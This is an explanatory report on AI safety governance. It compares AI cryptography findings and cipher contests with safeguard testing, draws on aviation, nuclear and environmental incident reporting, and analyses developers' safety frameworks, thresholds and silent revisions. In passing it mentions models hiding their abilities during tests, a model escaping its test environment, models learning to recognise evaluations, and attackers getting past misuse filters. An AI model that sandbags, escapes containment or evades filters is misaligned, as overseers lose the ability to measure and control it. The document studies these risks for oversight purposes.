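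In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Says It Found A Theoretical Way To Crack Encryption* (2026), Anthropic said it had tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat. It still rated ML-KEM and ML-DSA among the strongest schemes available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices, which are less efficient.

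The company had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on 16 November, two weeks before publication, and rumours started in the meantime. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) describes a weekend of speculation that an AI company had broken widely used encryption.

Cryptographers mostly welcomed the work. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT argued in NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) that people with the best AI models should be encouraged to attack cryptography, because nothing else would make it trustworthy. CIRG expected improvements to the attack but advised organisations to keep moving to the new standards, since a far smaller quantum computer would break the old methods. It also recommended combining schemes based on different mathematics and building systems in which one scheme can quickly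 replace another. On 3 December, NIST (2026) reaffirmed its confidence in its standards. It had already picked HQC, which doesn't use lattices, as a backup for ML-KEM.

The group also asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which schemes had resisted and how much effort they had spent on each. Anthropic had released the papers it considered most impactful. A paper on a successful attack tells readers about one scheme. If they also knew that the company had spent the same effort on five others and found nothing, they would have some reason to prefer those five. AI developers could publish the same kind of record of attempts to defeat their own safeguards.

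Openness has limits even in cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that three US agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (The Paypers, 2026) points out that they did not name the systems. That may be sensible if attackers could use the details, but it also means that outside cryptographers can't tell whether the agencies meant the lattice results or something more serious.

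### From ciphers to AI safeguards

One person broke Rainbow and two broke SIKE, working from published designs on ordinary computers. Few people can test an unreleased AI model this way. A developer can invite outside testers, but it has to guess who will have the useful idea. The organisers of a closed review of SIKE might not have thought to invite anyone who knew the 1997 theorem. Cryptography may also be losing some of this openness, since the best attacks of 2026 came from a company using models that most researchers didn't have.

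Security claims about cryptographic schemes are also unusually easy to test. HAWK's designers stated how much work an attack should take, and Anthropic released code that recovered a key with less work. Some AI safeguards allow similar demonstrations. If a developer claims that its filter blocks requests for help with a weapon, anyone who gets such help through the filter has refuted the claim. But the claim that a model isn't hiding its abilities during tests is much harder to refute quickly.

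Some cryptographic attacks are hard to check. Mythos Preview needed about a week to find its AES attack, and two researchers at Anthropic needed nearly a month to become confident it was right. As for the quantum result, Keegan Ryan of the security firm Trail of Bits pointed out in The Wall Street Journal's *Anthropic’s AI Finds Crack in Quantum-Proof Encryption Standards* that nobody has a machine to run it on. If AI models produce findings faster than people can verify them, a contest could end with a long list of alleged breaks and no agreed ranking.

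The slow pace of these contests is a bigger problem for the analogy. NIST published post-quantum standards eight years after launching the contest, and federal agencies have until the end of 2030 to move key exchange on their most important systems, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A slow contest works for ciphers because a cipher doesn't change while people study it, so an attack that failed in 2000 was still useful evidence in 2020. Evidence about an AI safeguard goes out of date much faster because models change, so an eight-year contest would choose a safeguard for models that nobody uses any more.

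During a cipher contest, people keep using the old cipher until NIST chooses a new one, so a candidate can fail without exposing anyone's data. But AI developers mostly test safeguards on models already in use, and they have no older safeguard known to be good enough to rely on in the meantime.

A shorter contest on a narrower question would avoid some of these problems. For example, developers could submit misuse filters for the same open-weight model, which anyone can download. Outsiders could then attack the filters for three months, with prizes for verified breaks. The winning filter could serve as the shared minimum standard for a year, with a runner-up built on a different assumption as a backup. Developers would still have to repeat the attacks on their own, stronger models before relying on the result.

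## How aviation, nuclear power and hospitals get failures reported

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

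### Why pilots report to NASA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* recounts that the FAA soon asked NASA to receive the reports instead, because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the programme. NASA knew how to study human error and had no power to punish anyone. It has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976, and the FAA helps pay for it.

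Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, drone operators and anyone else in aviation can file a report with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The reporter's name and contact details go on a separate strip of the form. The *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how NASA handles each report. Two analysts read it within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it as proof of filing. It then removes anything that could identify the people involved and destroys the original report.

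The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) protects people who report in two ways. The FAA may not use the report to punish anyone. If it learns of the reported violation in some other way, it may still record a violation, but it won't fine the reporter or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found her in violation during the previous five years, and she must have filed the report within ten days of the violation or of when she should have noticed it.

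| What a pilot reports | Who learns her name | Can the FAA fine or suspend her? |
|---|---|---|
| An inadvertent violation | NASA only | No, if she meets the other conditions |
| A deliberate violation that isn't a crime | NASA only | Yes, but only with evidence from elsewhere |
| An accident | NASA, the FAA and accident investigators | Yes |
| A crime | NASA, the FAA and the Justice Department | Yes |

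A pilot therefore loses almost nothing by reporting an honest mistake, and the receipt protects her if the FAA finds out anyway. In the earlier reporting condition, R is close to zero, and filing also reduces S. A company that has to report directly to its regulator doesn't get the same protection, but the FAA does offer companies something similar. It forgoes enforcement if they find a violation themselves, disclose it and promptly correct it (FAA 2020).

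### How a report leads to a repair

When a report describes a fixable hazard, NASA sends an anonymised alert to whoever is responsible. After one alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to repaint and enlarge an X on closed pavement and move it closer to the runway. Another alert led the FAA to correct two charts that showed a holding pattern in different directions. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of anonymised stories and a searchable database, so pilots can learn from incidents at other airlines.

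But NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (NASA, 2026) includes a report from a controller who saw a small plane and a jet on a collision course near Teterboro, New Jersey. The controller begged for changes to the approach route and wrote that colleagues had been "screaming about this for years". Everyone involved knew about the danger, but nobody with the authority to change the route had done so.

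The programme has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Monthly reports rose 36%, from 8,846 in February 2026 to 11,992 in June, but monthly alerts went from 36 to 35.

These numbers don't measure how safe flying is. Monthly reports to NASA have risen nearly 30-fold from about 400 in the programme's early days, without a matching rise in danger. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, which NASA (2021) attributed to the pandemic's effect on air traffic. Monthly reports to a smaller programme for business aviation fell from 210 to 146 in the first half of 2025. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) suggests that this could reflect winter weather early in the year, better safety or lower participation.

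NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) warns that the several thousand reports NASA gets each year of planes straying from their assigned altitude could be over half of all cases or a tiny fraction. One area may also seem to have more near-collisions than another only because its pilots know more about the reporting programme. The reports give a minimum number of events, so they can show that a hazard exists but not how common it is. They also contain errors. The FAA notes that even senior pilots' estimates of how far a plane dropped in turbulence often differ considerably from the flight recorder data.

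### Nuclear operators and the warning they missed

The American nuclear industry had a near miss similar to the one at Dulles. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio and let cooling water escape from the reactor. Because of misleading instrument readings, the operators thought the reactor had plenty of water and cut back the emergency supply. The reactor was running at only about 9% power, and after roughly 20 minutes the operators noticed the open valve and blocked the leak.

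In early 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's builder, Babcock & Wilcox, warned colleagues that the same mistake at full power could damage the fuel. The company didn't pass on new instructions to its other customers. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at another of its reactors, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators again cut back the emergency water, but this time they left the leak open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

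That December, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share operating experience and inspect plants. Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that self-regulation had transformed the industry. His title refers to the risk that another accident at any plant could turn the public and regulators against all the companies.

The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 2011 as a possible model for the oil industry. It found that INPO inspected each plant every two years with a team of about 20 people. About a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies' plants for that inspection only. The visiting engineers took what they learned back to their own plants. INPO also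 posted useful lessons on a private website without naming the plant.

INPO graded each plant from 1, the best, to 5, which meant a shutdown. About 40% of plants received a 1, and none had received a 5 since the late 1980s. INPO used what Rees called "management by embarrassment". Once a year, its president gathered the heads of all 26 operating companies in a private room and revealed every plant's grade. Anyone whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot.

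The industry's mutual insurer added financial pressure. It could look at the grades, but not keep copies, and it charged lower premiums for plants with the best ones. A company that left INPO would have had to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and no company had ever tried.

### What secrecy bought and what it cost

INPO has long argued that plant staff will speak frankly to its inspectors only if the assessments stay private. Secrecy may also help companies accept harsh criticism. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems in December 1984, including workers asleep on the job. INPO kept pressing the plant's operator, and in 1988 its criticism helped force out several of the company's top executives.

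But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, didn't order Peach Bottom to shut down until March 1987. For more than two years, people living nearby had no way to know what INPO's inspectors had found. The public still can't see INPO's grades, so outsiders can't test whether plants with good grades have fewer serious incidents. A group linked to the consumer advocate Ralph Nader fought for access to INPO's reports for nine years and lost in 1993. Rees could write his book only because one INPO member, the Tennessee Valley Authority, was a federal agency and had to release its copies of the reports on request.

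In 1985, a review commissioned by the industry recommended naming the best plants and those that needed special attention. StoneTurn, a consultancy that examined nuclear safety in 2011, noted that this was the only recommendation the industry rejected. StoneTurn suggested that the companies publish the findings themselves, which it thought would make INPO more powerful. Publication would put public pressure on weak plants, but staff might tell inspectors less if they expected to read the results in a newspaper. The industry could publish final grades and keep interviews confidential, which would probably preserve most of the candour.

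American nuclear plants improved after 1979. Automatic emergency shutdowns became much rarer, and the oil spill commission gave INPO some of the credit. It is hard to know how much INPO deserves, because it covered every plant, leaving none to compare against. Over the same period, the NRC also tightened its rules on training and control rooms, and operators gained experience. Some of the worst-performing plants closed, which raised the industry average without making the remaining plants any safer.

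Davis-Besse had a second near miss after more than two decades of INPO inspections. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the high-pressure water. The NRC had rated the plant in its top category just before the discovery. The plant's operator later agreed to pay $28 million over misleading statements to the NRC about the lid's condition. Sharing incident reports among companies wouldn't have helped much, because the plant's own staff had missed or played down the evidence.

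### Hospital units that reported more errors

A high number of reported errors can be a sign of good management. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson studied drug errors in eight units at two teaching hospitals. She surveyed staff about their unit's leadership and teamwork and compared their answers with the number of errors that researchers had detected over six months from what staff told them and from patients' records. She expected to find fewer errors in better-led units, but found more. The highest unit's error rate was about ten times the lowest's.

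A colleague who didn't know the error rates then visited the units. In some, nurses talked openly about mistakes and their managers treated errors as a normal part of complicated work, while in others nurses expected blame and kept quiet. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably more willing to reveal mistakes, rather than more prone to making them.

With only eight units, a correlation has to be above about 0.7 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, so the study can't show precisely how much leadership matters. It also had no complete count of errors, reported and hidden, to check the explanation against. Still, it shows why a regulator shouldn't rank organisations by the number of failures they report.

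### Companies that report their own pollution violations

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency has offered companies lower fines if they find, disclose and correct their own violations. A company that finds the violation through systematic checks can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine, and one that finds it another way can avoid 75% of that part. The agency can still take back any money the company saved by breaking the rules.

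*Coerced Confessions* (2008), by Jodi Short and Michael Toffel, examines which facilities used this offer. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had immunity from prosecution for what they reported, and if regulators had recently taken enforcement action there. So the offer of leniency seems to have worked best where companies also thought regulators were watching.

In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that regulators shifted enforcement away from companies that had reported themselves. These companies later improved their compliance and environmental performance, so the regulators' trust seems to have been justified. Self-reporting may have been partly a sign of good management rather than the cause of the improvement.

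*Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), also by Short and Toffel, used data from industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003 to study when companies keep their promises to police themselves. Companies were more likely to follow through if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and less likely if they had promised under an explicit threat of punishment. Companies with poor compliance records were also less likely to do so, although they had the most to improve. Self-policing therefore worked better as an addition to inspections than as a replacement for them.

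Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found in *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) that the violations companies reported were mostly minor compared with those the agency found, and were often failures to keep records or file paperwork. A programme can therefore receive thousands of honest reports that reveal little about the most important failures.

### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, a faulty sensor triggered software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. Boeing had the same national regulator, the FAA, and the same safety rules as other American aircraft makers, but the FAA had delegated much of the checking of the plane to Boeing employees.

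A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond to an unwanted MCAS activation within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing didn't give this result to the FAA, and some of the employees who represented the FAA inside the company knew about it and didn't pass it on either. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had experienced undue pressure.

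Boeing also discovered in 2017 that an alert meant to warn pilots when the plane's two sensors disagreed didn't work on most of the planes. It told neither the FAA nor the airlines until after the first crash. The FAA already offered leniency to manufacturers and companies with delegated authority that voluntarily disclosed apparent breaches of the rules, under its *Aircraft Certification Service Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2016). The missing alert could have counted as a breach. But the simulator result was a sign of danger and not clearly a breach, so the programme gave Boeing little reason to disclose it.

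Airline pilots couldn't have filled this gap by reporting to NASA, because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manuals and most of them didn't know it existed before the first crash. A reporting system for users can only collect what users notice, and the people who understood this danger worked for the manufacturer.

The FAA also failed to act on what it knew. After the first crash, its own analysis estimated that MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if it wasn't fixed, but the agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. Better reporting before the first crash might have saved both planes, but the FAA had enough information to ground the fleet before the second.

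In January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, mostly in compensation, to settle a criminal charge that it had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Investigators did not uncover what the company had withheld until after the two crashes.

### Which features need a common definition

A separate body for receiving reports can work without a common definition of an incident. NASA accepts any report that someone thinks worth filing. In one, a drone pilot flew too high because the controller displayed the altitude in the wrong units. Other pilots could learn from this without anyone deciding in advance that it counted as an incident. A body that collected reports of near misses from AI developers' employees could start in the same way, with plain descriptions of what went wrong.

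Finding a pattern across companies requires a common definition, though giving feedback about a single hazard doesn't. If three people describe the same fault in different words, somebody has to recognise that it's the same fault. NASA's analysts do this by sorting reports into standard categories, so reporters don't have to learn them. This work costs money, and according to the Flight Safety Foundation, flat funding has limited how many reports the programme can select for public use.

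Limits on how a regulator may use reports need to make clear which events they cover. A pilot can predict fairly well whether the FAA would call her mistake an accident or a crime. An AI engineer might not know whether a model that briefly escaped its test environment had caused an accident or a near miss. If only near misses were protected, she might not report the escape in case a lawyer later classified it as an accident.

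Penalties for concealment depend most on a common definition of a reportable failure, because a company can't be punished fairly for hiding something it didn't know it had to report. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress required manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about new planes, and specified that this included the possible failures of any system that controls the plane without a command from the pilots. The new laws that require AI incidents to be reported also have to define what counts as an incident.

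No precise definition of a reportable incident can anticipate every danger, and a company may decide that it need not report anything the definition leaves out. That is a good reason to combine a narrow duty to report with a broad voluntary channel, as American aviation does. Crews and airlines must file the reports that regulations require, and they can tell NASA about everything else.

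## What comparisons of AI developers' frameworks show

AI developers have published safety frameworks since 2023, long enough for outsiders to check whether developers have adopted each other's good ideas. If competing frameworks work as their supporters hope, other companies should eventually adopt a strong rule that one company introduces. Copying is easy in one respect, because anyone can read the frameworks online.

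Many AI developers' frameworks now share a general outline. When METR compared twelve of them in December 2025, all twelve described safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment, and eight did so for halting development.

Frameworks with the same headings can contain very different rules. Meta's framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covered automated AI research, harmful manipulation and misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers didn't intend. Cohere's dealt mostly with more everyday harms, such as malware and discriminatory outputs. OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework*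 (2025).

Such disagreements can be useful. If Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation reveal a serious problem and it publishes the results, OpenAI can reverse course.

### Strong rules that few others have copied

A count of headings can't show how much each developer promises. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) therefore scored the twelve developers on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. They calculated that a developer that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

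| Area | Median score | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who decides and who checks | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Finding possible risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The combined score takes the best of twelve scores on each criterion, so it will nearly always be higher than a typical framework's score. If every framework had earned 18% on every criterion, combining them would still give 18%. If each had fully met a random 18% of the criteria and none of the rest, the combination would have scored about 91%, the chance that at least one of the twelve met a given criterion (1 − 0.82¹²). The actual score of 54% is between the two, so the frameworks differ enough for developers to learn from each other, but they also leave out many of the same things.

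Most developers scored close to zero on looking for risks that nobody has identified yet. They concentrate on familiar categories such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. Their failures could therefore be correlated even without a shared standard, because twelve separately written frameworks can all miss the same danger.

The large gap on governance supports both sides of the argument about plural frameworks. Individual developers have come up with rules that others could use, but most others haven't adopted them. Anthropic scored 75% for having an executive responsible for risk. G42, Cohere and Microsoft scored 25% for mentioning a similar role, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve developers scored zero on internal audit.

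Other high-risk industries already have risk officers and audits, so developers could learn about them without years of experiments. They could also read Anthropic's version. The obstacle is therefore more likely to be adopting these measures than discovering them, perhaps because a powerful risk officer can delay a profitable release. A shared minimum standard could require such a role without preventing developers from trying different safeguards. These scores don't measure whether the role reduces failures, so that would still be worth checking.

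In risk analysis, by contrast, even the best practices combined reach only 39%. Developers therefore have much less to copy, and regulators have little to choose from if they want to prescribe a method. Developers still have good reason to try several approaches.

The scores are low partly because the criteria are demanding. Three of the study's six authors had helped write the AI risk management proposal on which the criteria were based, and a developer might reasonably think that some practices from nuclear power don't suit it. Stelling and colleagues also scored whether a framework contained a commitment without separately checking the commitment's quality, and acknowledged that this took subjective judgement. The ranking of two developers a few points apart means little, but the gap on governance is too large for these limitations to explain.

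Developers could also copy practices from international risk standards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), an Oxford research memo by Marta Ziosi and colleagues, compares these standards with developers' frameworks. ISO 31000, one of the best known, advises an organisation to decide how much risk it will accept before it assesses any particular risk, whereas AI developers usually start from what a model can do. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve developers' frameworks below 25% for defining tolerable risk, often because developers used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure them. Adopting ISO 31000 would give developers a common sequence of steps and some common vocabulary, but each would still set its own limit on risk.

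### Turning different thresholds into one floor

When two developers word their thresholds differently, outsiders can't easily tell which is more cautious. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues looked at three dangers and tried to find a floor for each that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI could all measure the same way.

| Danger | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | OpenAI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
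| Cyberattacks | No threshold | Help with attacks that adds severe expected harm | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: invents and carries out new ones | Possible at the lower level |
| Biological weapons | Lower: significant help for people with basic training. Upper: help for expert teams | Help for people with low to medium resources that adds severe expected harm | High: help for novices with known threats. Critical: new threats, or production without human help | Similar wording at the lower level, but no usable number |
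| Automated AI research | Progress at twice the expected rate | Progress "substantially accelerating" | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Feasible |

Two model releases in April 2026 show why the missing cyber threshold matters. In the simulated 32-step network intrusion, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did so in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and set up a programme for trusted users. Anthropic's framework had no cyber threshold, so it required no response to the higher success rate.

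Anterola and colleagues propose that developers strengthen their safeguards once a model's success rate on this simulation is distinguishable from zero. Every model would get the same budget of 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model processes), because models succeed more often with a larger budget. Both April models would have met this threshold.

The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, which is meant to prevent one lucky run from deciding the outcome. But with the type of interval it uses, a single success in ten attempts meets this requirement, since the lower end is then about 0.25%. The result also depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model with a 10% success rate would fail all ten attempts in about 35% of tests and stay below the floor. With 50 attempts, this would happen in only about 0.5% of tests.

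This floor doesn't depend on an estimate of harm. Anterola and colleagues use the expected-harm formula described earlier to compare thresholds and ways of releasing a model. For stolen login details, they assume 80 million attempts a year before AI, a 10% success rate and $10,000 of harm per success:

80,000,000 × 0.10 × $10,000 = $80 billion.

If AI increased the number of attempts by 10% and changed nothing else, it would add $8 billion a year. Across all the kinds of attack considered, a model like Mythos Preview would add an estimated $68 billion a year if anyone could use it through a public interface. To bring this below $1 billion, the developer would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access.

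These figures are illustrative. The authors chose the inputs themselves and fitted the baseline to a total of $500 billion a year, an outside estimate with a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They also assume that AI gives defenders no extra help, which raises the total. Public access exceeds the $1 billion mark anywhere in that range, but this conclusion depends on their assumptions about how much AI helps attackers. The formula is most useful for showing which quantities an auditor would need to measure, such as how often banned users get past identity checks.

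The three lower thresholds for biological weapons describe roughly the same danger, but developers still have no common way to measure it. Anthropic said in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model had crossed the company's own lower threshold.

An attacker has to complete a chain of steps, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If an AI model raised the chance of successful planning from 50% to 100%, it would at most double the overall chance unless it also helped with the physical work. Most tests measure knowledge and planning, but practical steps may limit an attacker most.

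There are also almost no real attacks to check such estimates against. Anthropic has run trials that compare experts working with and without a model. Experts scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the company's warning level of 2, while Opus 4.6 seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so these differences could be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues therefore specify what evidence a biological floor would need but do not set a number.

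A common test looks more feasible for automated AI research. Anthropic and OpenAI describe the danger using different speeds, but the two can amount to the same extra progress. Twelve months at double the normal speed produce 24 months' worth of progress, and three months at five times the normal speed produce 15 months' worth, so both add 12 months.

The proposed floor is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. Developers would measure progress with an index that combines many capability tests, such as the one from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mythos Preview scored 161 on Anthropic's version of this index, 16 points more than Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. That is a rate of 43.6 points a year, about 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4, so Anthropic had not reached the floor.

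Five times the trend is a lenient limit, because a company that kept up 2.7 times the trend for a whole year would exceed the doubling in Anthropic's own threshold without ever reaching the common floor. The trial calculation also based its trend on only two older models. It can't show whether AI caused the faster progress, since more computing power could have the same effect. Still, outsiders could repeat the calculation for every company as soon as new scores appeared, while a phrase like "substantially accelerating" gives them nothing to calculate.

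These results suggest adopting common tests one danger at a time. A regulator could start with the intrusion test and the progress index while several groups develop competing ways to measure biological risk. The regulator would have to update the rules often. By the time Anterola and colleagues published their comparison, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already released newer versions of the frameworks it quoted.

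### Revisions that readers can't follow

Older comparisons have gone out of date even faster. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) lists every public version of the developers' frameworks up to July 2026. By then, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI had all replaced the versions that METR counted in December 2025.

OpenAI still had its April 2025 framework in May 2026, when it added a companion document about new legal requirements and called the older framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August, OpenAI was rewriting the April 2025 framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

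Frequent revision is a good sign if developers are learning from experience, but others can learn from a revision only if they can see what changed. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers and traced 710 commitments, including new ones. A change counted as material if it altered what the developer had to do, for example by narrowing the commitment's scope, raising the threshold that triggers it or replacing "will" with "may". Zhu also asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

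Meta clearly announced one weakening of its framework. The old version barred the release of models that reached its "high" risk level, and Meta recorded the change from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" in its changelog. Microsoft partly announced a weakening of its own framework. It had promised to discuss improvements every six months and changed this to at least every twelve, but its changelog entry referred only to "adjusting" the schedule. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling external research and government access to its models. In 2025 it replaced this promise with a discretionary clause about outside evaluations, and it did not include the change among the twelve items in its changelog.

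Zhu defines the *silent revision rate* as the share of material changes that the developer doesn't identify. On the strict test, a partly announced change counts as silent. On the lenient test, a change counts as silent only if the developer's account doesn't mention it at all.

| Changes for which the developer published an account | Number | Silent, strict test | Silent, lenient test |
|---|---|---|---|
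| All material changes | 392 | 64% | 30% |
| Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% | 33% |
| Commitments strengthened | 54 | 52% | 30% |

The other 151 changes were new commitments. Developers were more likely to be unclear about weakening a rule than about strengthening one. The difference almost disappears on the lenient test, because they mentioned the subject of a weakened rule about as often as that of a strengthened one. Google DeepMind, for instance, said it had "sharpened" its thresholds, but in one of them it had replaced progress accelerating "e.g. 2x" from 2020–2024 rates with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which is harder to check.

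A long account of a revision doesn't necessarily identify most of the changes. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision ran to more than 14,000 words but, under the strict test, did not identify 67% of the changes. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more changes, though eight revisions are too few to establish a pattern.

Zhu also found that 75% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them to another document. If the 173 new commitments are also counted as changes, the share falls to about 48%. The 75% figure counts changes that made a commitment both stronger and weaker as weakenings. Without these mixed cases, it falls to 70%.

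A framework can also improve while many of its clauses become weaker. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for safeguards, but Zhu counted 30 commitments that were weakened, removed or relocated and only 2 that were strengthened. ailabwatch, a critic of the new version, still called it "clearly better but underspecified" in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Zhu's count gives a minor change to a meeting schedule the same weight as the loss of a promise to stop training, so it can't measure whether a framework has become safer overall.

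The coding is another reason for caution. Claude models did the first pass, the author decided disputed cases, and no other person coded the changes independently. A review of disputed cases lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%, so the strict rate seems more stable. Other Claude models agreed closely about which commitments had changed but less about whether developers had announced the changes. Models from one family may make the same mistakes, and Anthropic, which built them, was among the companies studied.

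The overall rate also leaves out the best-documented and worst-documented revisions. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five revisions, and Zhu excluded those revisions from the 64%. xAI published no account of its four revisions, so Zhu couldn't calculate a rate for them. Version numbers can be unreliable too. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework without changing the number, and the new text no longer covered models that merely matched the best existing ones.

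Marked-up copies would be easy to standardise, because every developer could use them while keeping its own safety rules. Readers would still need an explanation of each important change. If a developer drops a test because models have learned to recognise it, other developers should know, but they can't learn from a crossed-out paragraph whether the test was useless or just expensive.

### What Anthropic changed about pausing

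Anthropic's promise to pause development changed a lot over a few versions of its framework. The first version, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training or delay release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. The May 2025 version still said the company would pause training if a new model needed stronger security than it had in place.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this with a narrower promise. It applies when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic then requires a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risks, and will delay development and release as needed. The duty to delay ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

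Suppose three companies with this rule are within weeks of each other. None has a significant lead, so none has to delay. If one pulls a year ahead, it has to slow down, but only until the others get close. The rule therefore gives the least protection in a close race, which is also when the racing models described earlier predict the most risk-taking.

Anthropic announced this change openly, arguing that some risks need action by the whole industry and that its own commitments should be achievable under current conditions. The new version separates what Anthropic promises to do from what it recommends for all developers. The argument has some force, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful competitor take the lead. But it supports a common rule about pausing, which doesn't exist yet, and the public has meanwhile lost a promise that didn't depend on other companies.

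Other changes are easy to miss. Anthropic dropped its commitment to keep a list of abilities, including cyberattacks, that might need stronger safeguards. It also moved its promises about security audits to a separate compliance document without explaining the connection in its account of the revision. It later removed three earlier versions of that document from its website, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

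The rewrite also added 26 commitments, and Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models. Other developers could learn more from these reports than from a strict promise, if the reports describe what went wrong in enough detail. By 8 July 2026, Anthropic had published four more versions of the framework, each with a marked-up copy. Zhu examined the first of these four and found that it weakened four commitments and added one.

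### Clauses about what rivals do

Like Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have commitments that depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In September 2025, Google DeepMind also began to take into account the *marginal risk* of a release, the danger it adds to what competitors' models already make possible.

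The choice of baseline can greatly change how much risk a new model appears to add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that novices complete a dangerous laboratory task 5% of the time with the tools of 2021, 20% with publicly available AI models, and 22% with a new model. OpenAI's threshold for biological risk uses 2021 as its baseline, so the new model adds 17 percentage points, compared with 2 if the baseline is the models already publicly available.

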